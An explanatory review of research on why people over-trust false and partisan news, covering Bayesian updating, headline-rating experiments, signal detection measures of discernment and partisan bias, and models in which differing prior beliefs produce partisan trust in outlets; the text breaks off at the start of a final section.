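# Why people over-trust false and partisan news: prior beliefs, motivated reasoning and source identity

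## What it means to trust news too much, and how researchers test it

People tend to rate news that suits their politics as truer than news that does not, whether or not it is true. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied this tendency closely since the 2016 US presidential election, when false stories spread widely on Facebook. In July 2016, for example, a website called WTOE 5 News falsely reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. The site's "About" page described most of its articles as satire or fantasy, but the article itself carried no such notice. Snopes, a fact-checking site, refuted the story on 10 July in *Did Pope Francis Shock World by Endorsing Donald Trump for President?* (2016), but it kept spreading. The news outlet BuzzFeed counted 960,000 reactions, shares and comments on Facebook, as IBTimes UK reported in *Fake election coverage got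 more Facebook engagement than real news*. According to PolitiFact, no other election story, real or false, drew as many in the last three months of the campaign.

Three weeks after the vote, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,809 Americans for *BuzzFeed Fake News* (2016) whether they had seen or heard about the story that the pope had endorsed a candidate, and 19% said yes. Ipsos then asked 330 people, roughly the number who recalled it, how accurate the headline was. Of these, 28% called it very accurate and 36% somewhat accurate, although popes do not endorse political candidates, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Pope warns about fake news* (2016).

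Readers who called the story accurate may have had different reasons. Some may have already thought a papal endorsement fairly likely, while others may have wanted it to be true or trusted the friend who posted it. Some may not have believed it at all and given the answer that favoured their candidate. All of these readers would tell a pollster much the same thing, so researchers have had to design experiments that distinguish between these reasons.

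### The terms

False news means reports presented as news whose central factual claim is false. Researchers usually rely on fact-checkers to establish that. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is the wider term for false or misleading content, whatever the motive, though experts disagree about the definition. In a survey of 150 specialists cited in *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025), 43% defined misinformation as false and misleading information, while 30% added that people spread it unintentionally. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, leave motive out of their definition, partly because it is hard to prove. The Pope story was false news. Whether it was also disinformation depends on whether the writers at a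 self-described satire site meant readers to take it literally.

Some researchers use the older phrase "fake news" more narrowly. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) use it only for articles that are intentionally and verifiably false and could mislead readers. Their definition excludes honest reporting mistakes, false statements by politicians, and stories that are slanted but not false.

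Partisan news favours one political side, and it may be true, slanted or false. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Online Appendix*, class a true 2016 headline about Hillary Clinton stumbling at a 9/11 memorial ceremony as favouring Trump. News is congenial when it supports the reader's side or views, so this headline was congenial to Trump's supporters and uncongenial to Clinton's.

### What the evidence warrants

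To over-trust a report is to give it more credence than one's evidence warrants; to under-trust it is to give it less. This definition needs a standard for what evidence warrants, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that says how far new information should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance that a claim is true amounts to odds of 1 to 4, one chance for it against four. The rule is then:

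odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false.

Suppose a reader's prior belief is that a rumour about a senator has a 20% chance of being true. Her newspaper would run the story with a probability of 60% if the rumour were true and 10% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 6. When the story appears, her odds should rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which makes her 60% confident. She has over-trusted the paper if she comes away 90% sure, and under-trusted it if she stays at 20%. If she had started at one chance in a thousand, as she might with a rumour about the pope that conflicts with what she knows about popes, the same ratio would have raised her confidence to only about 0.6%.

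Allcott and Gentzkow model producers of false news as firms whose reports have no connection with the truth. Such a firm is as likely to run a story when it is false as when it is true, so the ratio is 1. A reader who knew this should not change her belief at all, but readers seldom know it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats partial trust as a weighted average of two descriptions of a source, the one the reader is given and a less favorable one. The reader above might give half her weight to the newspaper's stated record and half to the suspicion that it would run the story 35% of the time regardless of the facts. With those doubts, it would be irrational for her to take the story at face value, because the ratio drops from 6 to about 2.1 and the report should raise her belief from 20% to only about 35%.

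By this standard a false belief need not be a mistake of reasoning. Someone who reads an outlet that gets 99 reports in 100 right should be about 99% confident in each, and about once in a hundred stories she will be confidently wrong without having over-trusted the outlet. Some evidence suggests that people do adjust their trust in this way. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly assigned participants to a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and quicker ones, on whichever kind was rare in their feed, so people used to true headlines believed more of the false ones. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a replication with incentives. But participants also carried the habit into new surroundings, where it can lead to over-trust. For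 example, a reader over-trusts WTOE 5 News if she gives it the confidence she learned to place in a good newspaper.

Trusting news too little gets less attention than trusting it too much. In the third presidential debate of 2016, Trump refused to say whether he would concede if he lost. A supporter who dismissed that report trusted it too little, since the debate was shown live on television. In an experiment that uses only false news, a person who disbelieves everything does as well as a person who can tell true from false. Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, reviewed 759 studies and found that fewer than half showed participants both true and false information. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments that did, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated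 true news as clearly more accurate than false news, but they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news.

A true story can also mislead. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* accurately reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that health authorities were investigating, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine killed him. Van der Linden and colleagues note that it became the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of that year, and they cite estimates that it damaged attitudes towards vaccination much more than stories that fact-checkers had flagged. Readers were right to believe the headline, but those who concluded that the vaccine caused the death over-trusted the story. Researchers who asked them only whether the headline was accurate would not detect that mistake.

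### An early survey and its invented headlines

Allcott and Gentzkow surveyed 1,208 US adults from an online panel in the week of 28 November 2016 and weighted the answers to match the population. Each respondent saw 15 headlines from a pool of 30, half of them favourable to Clinton and half to Trump. The pool held major and minor true stories, false stories that had circulated (including the Pope's endorsement), and "placebo" headlines that the economists had made up. In one placebo, Clinton Foundation staff were guilty of spending charitable funds on alcohol for parties in the Caribbean; other respondents read the same story about the Trump Foundation. The economists asked respondents whether they recalled seeing each headline before the election, and whether their best guess at the time would have been that it was true.

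About 15.3% of respondents recalled the average false story that had circulated, and 14.1% recalled the average placebo, a story nobody could have seen. The shares who both recalled and believed them were 7.9% and 8.3%, respectively. Allcott and Gentzkow used the placebo rate to measure false memory and subtracted it from the rate for false stories. This left 1.2 percentage points of true recalled exposure, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The subtraction is valid if people forget nothing they saw and the placebos are exactly as plausible as the false stories that circulated. Allcott and Gentzkow adjusted the placebos in a pilot survey to match the false stories' plausibility. They could not guarantee that people forgot nothing, and forgetting would make the 1.2 points too low.

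This also casts doubt on the Ipsos figures. That poll had no placebos, so some of the 19% who remembered the Pope story had probably never seen it. Allcott and Gentzkow suggest that people decide whether they have seen a story partly by how plausible it seems. If so, people who were ready to believe the endorsement were more likely to "recall" it, and the 64% who called it at least somewhat accurate don't represent the general public.

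The survey also gave an early measure of partisan tilt. Allcott and Gentzkow scored belief as 1 for yes, 0.5 for not sure and 0 for no. Democrats believed pro-Clinton headlines 17.2 percentage points more than pro-Trump ones, and Republicans believed pro-Trump headlines 14.7 points more than pro-Clinton ones. The difference between the two parties' tilts was not statistically significant. The tilt was stronger among people whose social media friends mostly backed the same candidate, and weaker among voters who decided late. Allcott and Gentzkow did not claim to know the cause. The polarised beliefs could reflect Bayesian readers starting from different priors, or motivated reasoning, in which people process information to favour a conclusion they want to hold, beyond what priors and evidence justify. Some respondents may also just have been cheering for their party.

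### The headline task

Later researchers mostly use a common procedure, which Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) describe in unusual detail in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. Sultan and colleagues began with about 225 headlines that Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) had compiled for *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*. The true headlines came from mainstream outlets, and the false ones were claims that fact-checkers had rejected. Sultan and colleagues dropped any headline that a large majority had judged correctly in the original pretest, and any that a large majority had judged incorrectly.

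To measure political slant, the team asked people to assume each headline was entirely accurate and rate how favourable it would be to Democrats versus Republicans on a seven-point scale. They discarded headlines near the middle of the scale, asked 150 new people to rate 96 of the rest, and removed those that many already knew. They divided the remaining 64 into two sets of 32. Each set had eight true and eight false headlines that favoured Democrats, and eight of each that favoured Republicans.

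The 760 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, saw one set of headlines formatted as Facebook posts, each with a picture, a byline and a source. For each post, they said whether it was accurate, how confident they were and whether they had seen it before. They earned five pence for each correct judgment, and the researchers told them afterwards which headlines were false. Participants with no time limit got 72.7% right. Researchers use such answers to calculate discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, and use signal detection measures to separate it from a general tendency to call headlines true. They also compare each person's party with each headline's slant to identify which headlines were politically congenial to that person. The format varies between studies, and participants in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* read 80 headlines in plain black text.

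Pennycook and colleagues warn that the choice of items can decide the result. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* deliberately used 16 headlines on which Republicans and Democrats had disagreed widely in a pretest. This is a sensible way to study partisan bias, but it will probably make the bias look larger than it would across ordinary news. Many researchers also avoid borderline cases. *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* used only items that Snopes had rated entirely true or entirely false, which excludes most of what makes partisan news hard to judge. Pfänder and Altay found three papers whose researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards credulity. The mild scepticism in the pooled results may therefore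 be due in large part to how researchers selected the items.

The task also leaves out much of how people encounter news. Participants do not choose what to read, although Pfänder and Altay suggest that avoiding unreliable sources may be people's main protection in daily life. They see neither the full article nor competing coverage. They also answer quickly. In a pilot for Sultan and colleagues, the median judgment took 6.9 seconds, and a six-second limit in the main experiment lowered accuracy to 69.6%. In the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, the typical text was one or two sentences long, and fewer than 7% of studies had any delay between reading and measurement, whereas a disinformation campaign may repeat a message for months. Asking whether a headline is accurate may make people more careful than they are when scrolling. Half the items are false, a far higher share than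 in most people's news, so a level of confidence in news that serves readers well in daily life hurts their performance in the experiment.

A wrong answer in the headline task is a false belief, but it is over-trust only if the participant's evidence did not support it. To establish that, researchers need to know what the participant believed beforehand and how reliable they thought the source was, and an accuracy rating alone includes neither.

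### Believing, sharing and being harmed

Van der Linden and colleagues report that people sometimes share stories they know to be false because they expect social rewards or find the stories entertaining. Researchers therefore ask about sharing and accuracy separately. The participants in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* rated each headline on two six-point scales, one for accuracy and one for how likely they would be to share it. The sharing rating measures only a stated intention, but *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* reports that such answers correlate with actual sharing on Twitter.

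A false belief does harm mainly by changing what someone does, such as how they vote or whether they vaccinate a child, but the effect shrinks between belief and action. Van der Linden and colleagues judge the influence of misinformation to be typically very large on beliefs, modest on attitudes and small on intentions. Few researchers have measured its effect on behaviour. Of the studies in Murphy and colleagues' review, 78% measured belief, 18% measured the intention to share and under 2% measured any behaviour. The only offline behaviour among them was how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory.

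A committed Trump voter who believed the Pope story would have voted for Trump anyway, but someone who found it absurd and posted it as a joke could have passed it to an undecided Catholic. False news can harm even readers who believe none of it because, according to Allcott and Gentzkow, people grow more sceptical of legitimate outlets when they cannot easily tell them from fake ones.

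## How strongly political agreement shifts judgments of true and false

People can do badly in the headline task because they can't tell true headlines from false ones, or because they are too ready or too reluctant to call any headline true. Pfänder and Altay illustrate the difference with two imaginary studies. In one, participants accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. In the other, they accept 80% and 50%. Both groups accept true headlines 30 percentage points more often than false ones, so they tell the two apart equally well. But the first group rejects half of the true headlines, while the second believes half of the false ones. Researchers who study partisan news want to know whether political agreement with a headline changes readers' ability to tell true from false or their readiness to call any headline true.

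### Signal detection theory

Psychologists separate the two using signal detection theory, a mathematical method for analysing tasks in which people sort items into two classes. In the headline task, a participant's hit rate is the share of true headlines that she calls true, and her false alarm rate is the share of false headlines that she calls true.

The theory assumes that a reader forms an impression of how plausible each headline is. Her impressions of true headlines and of false headlines follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for true headlines. She calls a headline true when her impression of it exceeds her acceptance threshold. Discernment, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages is written c, which is positive if she leans towards scepticism and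 negative if she leans towards credulity.

Nobody can observe these impressions, but researchers can work back to them from the answers. They use a function, z, that converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The formulas are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

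partisan bias = c for uncongenial headlines − c for congenial headlines

In Pfänder and Altay's two imaginary studies, d' is 0.84 both times, while c is +0.42 in the first and −0.42 in the second.

The formulas cannot show whether partisans consciously apply a looser standard to congenial news, although the word "threshold" suggests that they do. A reader who found every congenial headline more plausible, true or false, but applied the same standard throughout would give the same answers as a reader who lowered her threshold for congenial headlines. Partisan bias therefore describes a pattern in people's answers that either different prior beliefs or wishful thinking could produce.

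### A worked example

The rates below come from an experiment in which Stein and colleagues tested whether people mean what they say about false news.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 68.1% | 52.1% | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| Uncongenial | 40.0% | 26.2% | 0.38 | +0.45 |

Participants accepted 68.1% of true headlines and 52.1% of false ones when the headlines suited their politics, compared with 40.0% and 26.2% when they did not. Their ability to tell true from false was nearly the same for both kinds of headline (d' = 0.42 and 0.38), but their threshold for accepting a headline was 0.71 standard deviations lower for congenial ones (c = −0.26 versus +0.45). As a result, they accepted false headlines that suited them more often than true headlines that did not.

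A bias of this size lowers overall accuracy only slightly. These participants judged about 57.5% of headlines correctly. With the same average discernment but a single threshold, midway between those they applied to congenial and uncongenial headlines, they would accept 54.3% of true headlines and 38.5% of false ones, and be right 57.9% of the time. The bias mainly affects which false stories people believe. Without it, belief in congenial false headlines would fall from 52.1% to 38.5%, but belief in uncongenial ones would rise from 26.2% to 38.5%.

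Better discernment would help less than expected against false news that fits people's politics. If these participants had twice the discernment but kept the same thresholds for judging a headline true, they would still accept about 44% of the false headlines that fit their politics.

### The average across experiments

The broadest evidence comes from Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, which combines 303 results from 67 articles covering 2,167 news items. Most of the articles reported only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay could not calculate d' and c for all of them. Instead, they measured discernment with Cohen's d, the average rating of true news minus that of false news, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. It was 1.12, which is large, and participants rated true news higher on average in 298 of the 303 results. In the 22 articles with data available for each participant,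 about 80% of participants rated true news higher than false news.

Pfänder and Altay measured scepticism by taking how far participants rated true news below the top of the scale and subtracting how far they rated false news above the bottom. A positive score means that people doubted true news more than they believed false news. The average was 0.32, a small lean towards scepticism. This lean was much less uniform than discernment, as only 203 of the 303 results and 59% of individual scores were positive.

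Researchers in 14 of the papers showed the same participants both congenial and uncongenial news. The scepticism score was −0.20 for congenial news, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.58 for uncongenial news, a difference of 0.78. Discernment differed by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.17) rules out a large difference. On average, then, people are about as good at telling true from false when the news goes against their side, but they are more sceptical of all of it.

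The 0.78 for politics overstates its effect relative to the 1.12 for discernment, because the scepticism score counts the same shift in ratings twice. If participants rate uncongenial headlines, both true and false, 0.39 standard deviations lower than congenial ones, their error on true news grows by 0.39 and their error on false news shrinks by 0.39, so the scepticism score rises by 0.78. The comparable effect of politics is therefore about 0.39, and whether a headline was true affected ratings nearly three times as much as whether it was politically congenial. The ratio is probably lower for political news alone, because the 1.12 also covers other topics, and participants were somewhat worse at telling true from false in political news than in news about COVID-19.

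### Experiments with strongly partisan news

Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, applied signal detection theory in four experiments with 2,423 American Democrats and Republicans. They chose headlines that were plainly about one of the two parties and left out those with a looser connection, such as headlines about COVID-19. They also dropped true stories that seemed too widely known and any headline whose truth seemed ambiguous. Then they asked 120 liberals and 120 conservatives to rate the slant of the rest, and kept only those that both groups rated as clearly favouring the same party. The final set had 15 true and 15 false headlines favouring each party. Participants saw them without a source.

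In the first experiment, participants' discernment did not differ significantly between congenial and uncongenial headlines, but their thresholds differed greatly. The pattern was the same among the 289 participants in the fourth experiment who judged whether each headline was true before deciding whether to share it. Their discernment (d′) was 0.58 for congenial headlines and 0.55 for uncongenial ones. Their threshold (c) was −0.23 for congenial headlines and +0.57 for uncongenial ones, and the difference of 0.80 is their partisan bias. Someone with these scores would accept 70% of true and 48% of false congenial headlines, but only 38% of true and 20% of false uncongenial ones.

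People with better discernment showed about as much partisan bias as others. Across the four experiments, the correlation between discernment and partisan bias in judgments of truth ranged from −0.02 to 0.17. To test which better predicts belief in false news, Gawronski and colleagues calculated each participant's discernment and partisan bias from half of the headlines, then used both to predict how many false headlines the participant accepted in the other half. Partisan bias predicted belief in congenial false headlines, with standardised coefficients of 0.38 and 0.44 depending on which half they predicted, while the coefficients for discernment were only −0.07 and −0.02. People with more partisan bias also believed fewer uncongenial false headlines, as one would expect.

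This analysis was exploratory and may understate how much people differ in discernment. Each half of the set contained only seven or eight headlines of each kind, so each person's scores were noisy. If people differ less in discernment than in partisan bias, the noise would obscure differences in discernment more than differences in bias.

Truth mattered even less when participants decided what to share. In the fourth experiment, those who answered only the sharing question had a d' of 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.01 for uncongenial ones, so they were almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones. Their partisan bias was 0.88, about as large as in judgments of truth. Participants who first had to say whether each headline was true showed a smaller sharing bias of 0.48, mainly because they were more reluctant to share congenial headlines. They were only slightly better at distinguishing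 true from false headlines when deciding what to share.

Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, found a similar pattern in Argentina. Their study is a registered report, so the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected the data. They showed 1,353 supporters of the country's two main coalitions 30 statements by politicians, half of them true and half false according to the fact-checking organisation Chequeado. A separate sample of 1,210 people rated how well each statement matched the views of each coalition's voters. For every standard deviation by which a statement suited a participant's side better, the acceptance threshold fell by 0.66. Discernment rose by 0.08, in an analysis that was not part of the plan.

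The American figures compare two categories of headline, while the Argentine figure measures the threshold shift per standard deviation of political fit. The shift between a statement one standard deviation above average in fit and a statement one standard deviation below is therefore about 1.3. That is larger than in the American experiments, but the sample and materials may explain the difference. The researchers recruited through the comment sections of news websites to attract polarised participants. They also showed each statement with the politician's name and photograph, which gave people who distrusted the speaker a reason to doubt the statement regardless of its content.

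People's thresholds for calling a claim true can also shift over matters other than party. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (2026) analyses a 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 19 European and American countries, taken during Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine. In countries with a freer press, respondents were better at judging pro-Russian claims, but their tendency to call statements true or false also differed between pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements, in line with the dominant story in their media.

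### Whether truth or politics weighs more

Until recently, most evidence suggested that people's judgments of whether news is true depend more on its actual truth than on whether it agrees with their politics. A 2021 review put the effect of truth at more than four times that of political agreement, according to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*. *When Politics Trumps Truth* (Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues, 2024) found that political agreement had the larger effect.

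In early 2020, the researchers recruited an online sample that matched the US census on traits such as age, race and education. Each participant saw eight headlines about Donald Trump, then president, mixed with eight unrelated ones. The true headlines came from reputable outlets, and the researchers invented the false ones. Some false headlines were fairly plausible, while others were outlandish, such as a report that Trump had dressed as the pope for a Halloween gala with orgies. The headlines carried no sources, and a cover story about memory and communication concealed the purpose of the study. Participants rated how likely each headline was to be true on a scale from 1 to 5.

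Schwalbe and colleagues explored one part of their sample and then tested their findings on a larger "validation" part. There, supporters and opponents of Trump rated headlines that suited their politics 1.17 points higher than headlines that did not, but they rated true headlines only 0.51 points higher than false ones. They rated false headlines that suited their politics 0.65 points higher than true headlines that did not. Dolan (2024), in *Troubling study shows "politics can trump truth" to a surprising degree*, quotes the researchers' summary that political agreement mattered 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as truth.

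That range comes largely from the choice of units. In points on the scale, politics had about 2.2 times the effect of truth. But the effect of politics varied more from person to person, so dividing each effect by its own standard deviation shrinks the effect of politics more, and the ratio drops to about 1.5 in the exploratory part of the sample.

The choice of headlines affects the comparison between politics and truth more than the choice of units does. Researchers measure the effect of politics by comparing how Trump's supporters and opponents rate the same headline, which is congenial to one group and uncongenial to the other. To measure the effect of truth, they have to compare different headlines, so the result depends on how believable the false ones are. In the exploratory sample, participants rated true headlines 0.84 points higher than the outlandish false ones but only 0.14 points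 higher than the more plausible false ones. The overall effect of politics in that sample was 1.10 points, which is about 1.3 times the effect of truth if one counts only the outlandish headlines and about eight times if one counts only the more plausible ones.

When Schwalbe and colleagues allowed for the possibility that other headlines would give different results, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of truth widened from 0.46–0.56 to 0.28–0.74 points, while the interval for the effect of politics hardly changed.

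Schwalbe and colleagues also reanalysed their data with signal detection theory, counting every rating of "reasonably likely" or higher as a judgment that the headline was true. Their results can therefore stand beside those of the other two American experiments:

| Experiment | d', congenial | d', uncongenial | c, congenial | c, uncongenial | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.26 | +0.45 | 0.71 |
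| Gawronski and colleagues, fourth experiment | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.23 | +0.57 | 0.80 |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, validation sample | 0.39 | 0.29 | −0.37 | +0.33 | 0.70 |

The three teams used different headlines and participants but found nearly the same partisan bias. In all three experiments, this bias was larger than discernment, meaning that people's judgments depended more on whether a headline agreed with their politics than on whether it was true.

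The average experiment in the meta-analysis differs from these mostly in showing a larger effect of truth. Expressed as Cohen's d, the effect of truth is about 0.3 in the worked example, compared with an average of 1.12 in the meta-analysis. The effect of politics is just under 0.6, compared with 0.39. The disagreement among researchers about whether truth or politics weighs more is therefore mainly about how easy false news is to recognise, which depends on the false news they use. Gawronski and colleagues made the task harder by removing well-known true stories.

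Response scales and samples account for some of the remaining disagreement. Pfänder and Altay found that discernment was about 0.4 lower in studies with yes-or-no questions or six-point scales than in studies with the common four-point scale, and 0.23 higher in American samples than elsewhere. The estimated effect of politics also depends on how researchers define a partisan. Schwalbe and colleagues found a standardised effect of 0.97 when they divided participants by their view of Trump, but 0.82 when they divided them by party, because some Republicans opposed Trump and some Democrats supported him.

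The Stanford team has suggested that participants in earlier studies did better because they could see each headline's source. The meta-analysis offers little support for this. Discernment was, if anything, slightly lower in studies that displayed sources, although those studies differed from the rest in many other ways. The team has also suggested that participants in earlier studies knew what the researchers were testing. Schwalbe and colleagues gave all their participants the cover story, so their experiment cannot show how much difference it made.

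### Gullibility and excessive doubt

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argued in a 2025 review that people reject true news that conflicts with their politics much more than they believe false news that fits them. In their view, public debate about misinformation, which is mostly about gullibility, has the problem backwards. They also argued that people are quite good at telling true news from false, and that partisan bias is strong and pervasive.

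The claim about partisan bias is well supported. The claim about discernment holds for the average experiment, but less well for difficult partisan headlines. With a d' of 0.58, a person with a neutral threshold would judge only 61% of headlines correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

Several results seem to support the claim that people reject uncongenial truths more often than they believe congenial falsehoods. In the worked example, participants rejected 60% of uncongenial true headlines and believed 52% of congenial false ones. The scores from Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment correspond to 62% and 48%. Pfänder and Altay likewise concluded that people are too sceptical of news they disagree with, but not too gullible about news they agree with.

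However, these comparisons depend on how sceptical people are of news in general, which varies with the experiment's design. In the meta-analysis, the scepticism scores were −0.20 for congenial news and 0.58 for uncongenial news, an average of 0.19. If participants had been neutral on average, with the same gap between the scores, the scores would have been −0.39 and +0.39, and the two errors would have been equally large.

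The worked example shows how easily a change in threshold can reverse which error is more common. If the participants had lowered their threshold by 0.2 for every headline, their partisan bias would have stayed at 0.71, but they would have believed 60% of congenial false headlines and rejected only 52% of uncongenial true ones. Schwalbe and colleagues' participants had an almost neutral threshold overall, and their scores imply that each error occurred about 57% of the time.

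Shifts of this size are associated with fairly trivial features of an experiment. The scepticism score was 0.23 in studies that showed headlines as plain text, and 0.33 higher in those that added a picture and an introductory sentence, as a Facebook post does. The score was 0.51 in studies that used four-point scales and close to zero in those that used seven-point scales. The lean towards scepticism also reversed in the three papers with automatically collected headlines, so the finding that people doubt too much may not apply to news as they usually encounter it.

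Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate a person's general tendency to call news true or false from discernment and partisan bias (which they call myside bias). This makes the asymmetry easier to interpret. Partisan bias leads people to believe false news that fits their politics and to reject true news that doesn't, and their general tendency largely determines which error is more common.

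Evidence from Schwalbe and colleagues does not depend on the general threshold in the same way. In their validation sample, political agreement changed ratings of true headlines by 1.27 points and ratings of false headlines by 1.07. They concluded that resistance to true news was stronger than susceptibility to false news. But the outlandish false headlines may explain the gap. Many participants probably rated these near the bottom of the scale whatever their politics, which left little room for political disagreement to lower the ratings further. In the exploratory sample, political agreement changed ratings of the outlandish headlines by 0.88 points, but it changed ratings of the more plausible false headlines (1.20) and the true ones (1.17) by about the same amount.

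These comparisons include no politically neutral news, so they can't show whether partisans trust their own side's news too much or the other side's too little. Suppose people accept 68% of congenial true headlines and 40% of uncongenial ones. If they accepted 55% of neutral true headlines, they would be favouring their own side's news and doubting the other side's by similar amounts. If they accepted 68% of the neutral ones, the whole effect would be doubt about the other side's news. Pfänder and Altay therefore recommend that future studies include neutral items. Even then, the comparison would show only how people depart from their usual level of trust, which may itself be too high or too low for the evidence they have.

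A simpler reason to take the rejection of true news seriously is that true news is far more common. If 95 of every 100 stories a reader sees are true, then at the rates in the worked example she would reject 57 true stories out of 100 uncongenial ones, and believe only two or three false stories out of 100 congenial ones. The figure of 57 is probably too high, since Orchinik's experiments suggest that people become more trusting when most of what they see is true. But she would have to become very trusting before the false stories she believed outnumbered the true ones she rejected.

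## How different prior beliefs alone can produce partisan trust

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 49% of Democrats but only 16% of Republicans trusted The New York Times, while 10% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats trusted Breitbart, a right-wing news site. The figures come from Ad Fontes Media (2025), a company that rates outlets for bias. Two readers who cared only about the truth and reasoned without error could become just as divided if they started with different beliefs, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that either party lets loyalty decide whom to believe.

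### The argument and a worked example

People hold different beliefs about politics because they have had different experiences and heard different things. Someone who already thinks a claim is likely should also think that a report of it is likely to be right. Since accurate sources report true claims more often than inaccurate ones do, she should also think the source is more accurate, whether or not she wants the claim to be true.

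Suppose a newspaper that two readers have never seen before reports that a Democratic senator took a bribe. Before seeing the report, the Republican reader thought the bribe was 80% likely, and the Democratic reader thought it was 20% likely. Both think there is a 50% chance that the paper is accurate, in which case it runs the story only if the bribe happened. If the paper is inaccurate, it runs such a story half the time, whether or not the bribe happened.

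Before reading the story, the Republican and the Democrat both put the chance that the paper is accurate at 50%. For the Republican, the probability that the paper is accurate and runs the story is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability that it is worthless and runs the story is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After reading the story, she should put the chance that the paper is accurate at 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or 62%. For the Democrat, the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.25, so after reading the same story she should put it at 29%.

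Although the story moves the two readers further apart in their trust, it brings their beliefs about the senator closer together. The story had a 75% chance of appearing if the bribe happened and a 25% chance if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 3 for both readers. The Republican's odds that the bribe happened rise from 4:1 to 12:1, which makes her 92% confident, and the Democrat's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which makes her 43% confident.

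More stories can also drive their beliefs apart. Suppose the paper then reports other, unrelated claims. The Republican thinks each is 80% likely to be true, the Democrat thinks each is 20% likely, and nobody ever finds out which are true.

| Stories so far | Republican: paper is accurate | Republican: bribe happened | Democrat: paper is accurate | Democrat: bribe happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
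| 0 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 62% | 92% | 29% | 43% |
| 2 | 72% | 94% | 14% | 31% |
| 5 | 91% | 98% | 1% | 21% |

The second story is about something else, but it makes the Democrat less sure of the bribe because it gives her another reason to think the paper is worthless. After five stories, the readers are 77 percentage points apart on the bribe, up from 60 at the start.

This happens only because nobody checks the stories. If a court established that the bribe took place, and both readers accepted the verdict, both would put the chance the paper was accurate at 67% after the first story. If it established that there was no bribe, both would know the paper was worthless.

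### How far apart the priors have to be

In the headline task, a small difference in priors can produce a large partisan bias. A participant who wants to be right as often as possible should set her acceptance threshold at

c = −ln(prior odds) ÷ d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. When her discernment (d') is low, her impression of a headline tells her little about whether it is true, so she should rely heavily on what she believed beforehand. Participants in the experiment by Stein and colleagues had a d' of about 0.4 and a partisan bias of 0.71. By this formula, people who thought that 53% of congenial headlines and 46% of uncongenial ones were true would show the same bias.

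Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate small differences in belief, but ratings on a scale do not. Schwalbe and colleagues' participants rated congenial headlines 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale. If the five points are evenly spaced between 0% and 100%, that is a gap of 29 percentage points, and prior beliefs would have to differ by about as much to explain it on their own. Trump's supporters and opponents may well differ that much in what they expect of him, but we can't tell from the ratings.

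### Why outlets tell readers what they already believe

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled news outlets whose customers judge accuracy in this way. In their economic model, outlets slant their reports towards customers' prior beliefs to build a reputation for quality.

Suppose, in the worked example, that all of the newspaper's customers share the Republican's priors, and the newspaper discovers that the senator is innocent. If it reports the bribe anyway, its customers will think there is a 62% chance that the newspaper is accurate. If it truthfully reports that there was no bribe, they will think the chance is 29%. Both figures assume that a worthless newspaper would print either story equally often. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains in an account of the research that an outlet that cares about its reputation may therefore hold back a story it believes.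 Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this slant can leave everyone worse off, including the customers. Their model predicts less slant where customers receive independent evidence of the truth, which is easier to get about tomorrow's weather than about a politician's motives.

In this model, readers who want accurate news still reward outlets for slanting it, so a partisan press is weak evidence that its readers want their beliefs confirmed.

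### How a small bias becomes a large difference in trust

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows mathematically how readers can fail to learn which outlets are accurate, even if they use Bayes' rule and see any number of stories.

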